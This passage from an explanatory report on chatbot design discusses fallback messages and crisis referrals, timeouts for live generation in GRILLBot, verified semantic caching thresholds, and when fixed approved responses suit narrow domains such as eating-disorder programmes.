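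Saying that the chatbot doesn't know the answer is the safest wording, but it can leave someone in danger without help. The message should also say where to go next, as Brisa's did. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes an eating disorder chatbot that gives crisis contacts when it detects a risk, or ends the session with instructions. Someone must also be available to help the people the chatbot refers. NEDA, for example, was closing its telephone helpline while it promoted Tessa.

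A chatbot that generates replies live needs a fallback for when the model takes too long. Fischer, Mackie and colleagues (2024), in *GRILLBot In Practice*, used a language model for requests that their cooking and household chatbot couldn't otherwise handle. Instructions told the model what the chatbot could do, and safety classifiers checked its text. Larger models raised the average delay for these replies from 0.54 to 1.14 seconds. The developers allowed two seconds for generation, after which users got a stock reply. This happened for 1.7% of the requests that the chatbot couldn't otherwise handle and 19% of users' questions.

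Some systems combine approved and live text. AWS News' *Reducing hallucinations in LLM agents with a verified semantic cache* (2025) describes an AWS design that sends a verified answer when the similarity is above 80%, uses the nearest answer to guide a live model between 60% and 80%, and lets the model answer freely below 60%. The middle range is risky because the nearest answer may belong to a different question. When Xin and Abouelseoud had a model adapt rejected answers to users' questions, it judged 22% to 61% of the results incorrect, depending on the data. The test was strict, and some of those answers may have been acceptable, but none should count as approved text.

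### Where a fixed approved set works

A fixed set of approved responses works best when the chatbot leads the conversation, the subject is narrow and the facts change slowly. Suitable uses include opening hours, a museum tour, a guard's lines in a game and a structured health programme, such as the 30-minute session for people waiting for eating disorder treatment in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot in everyday use, though people who disliked it may have been less likely to complete the survey.

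Reusing approved responses works poorly for open conversation, breaking news and anything that depends on a user's own account or medical history. It also fails when requests share a pattern but each needs a different answer, such as "Book lane 3 for Tuesday" and "Book lane 4 for Thursday". *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested 10,000 artificial requests of this kind, and whenever ordinary similarity matching reused an answer, the answer was wrong. For such requests, the program should read the details and look up the answer, and reviewers can approve the template that presents it.
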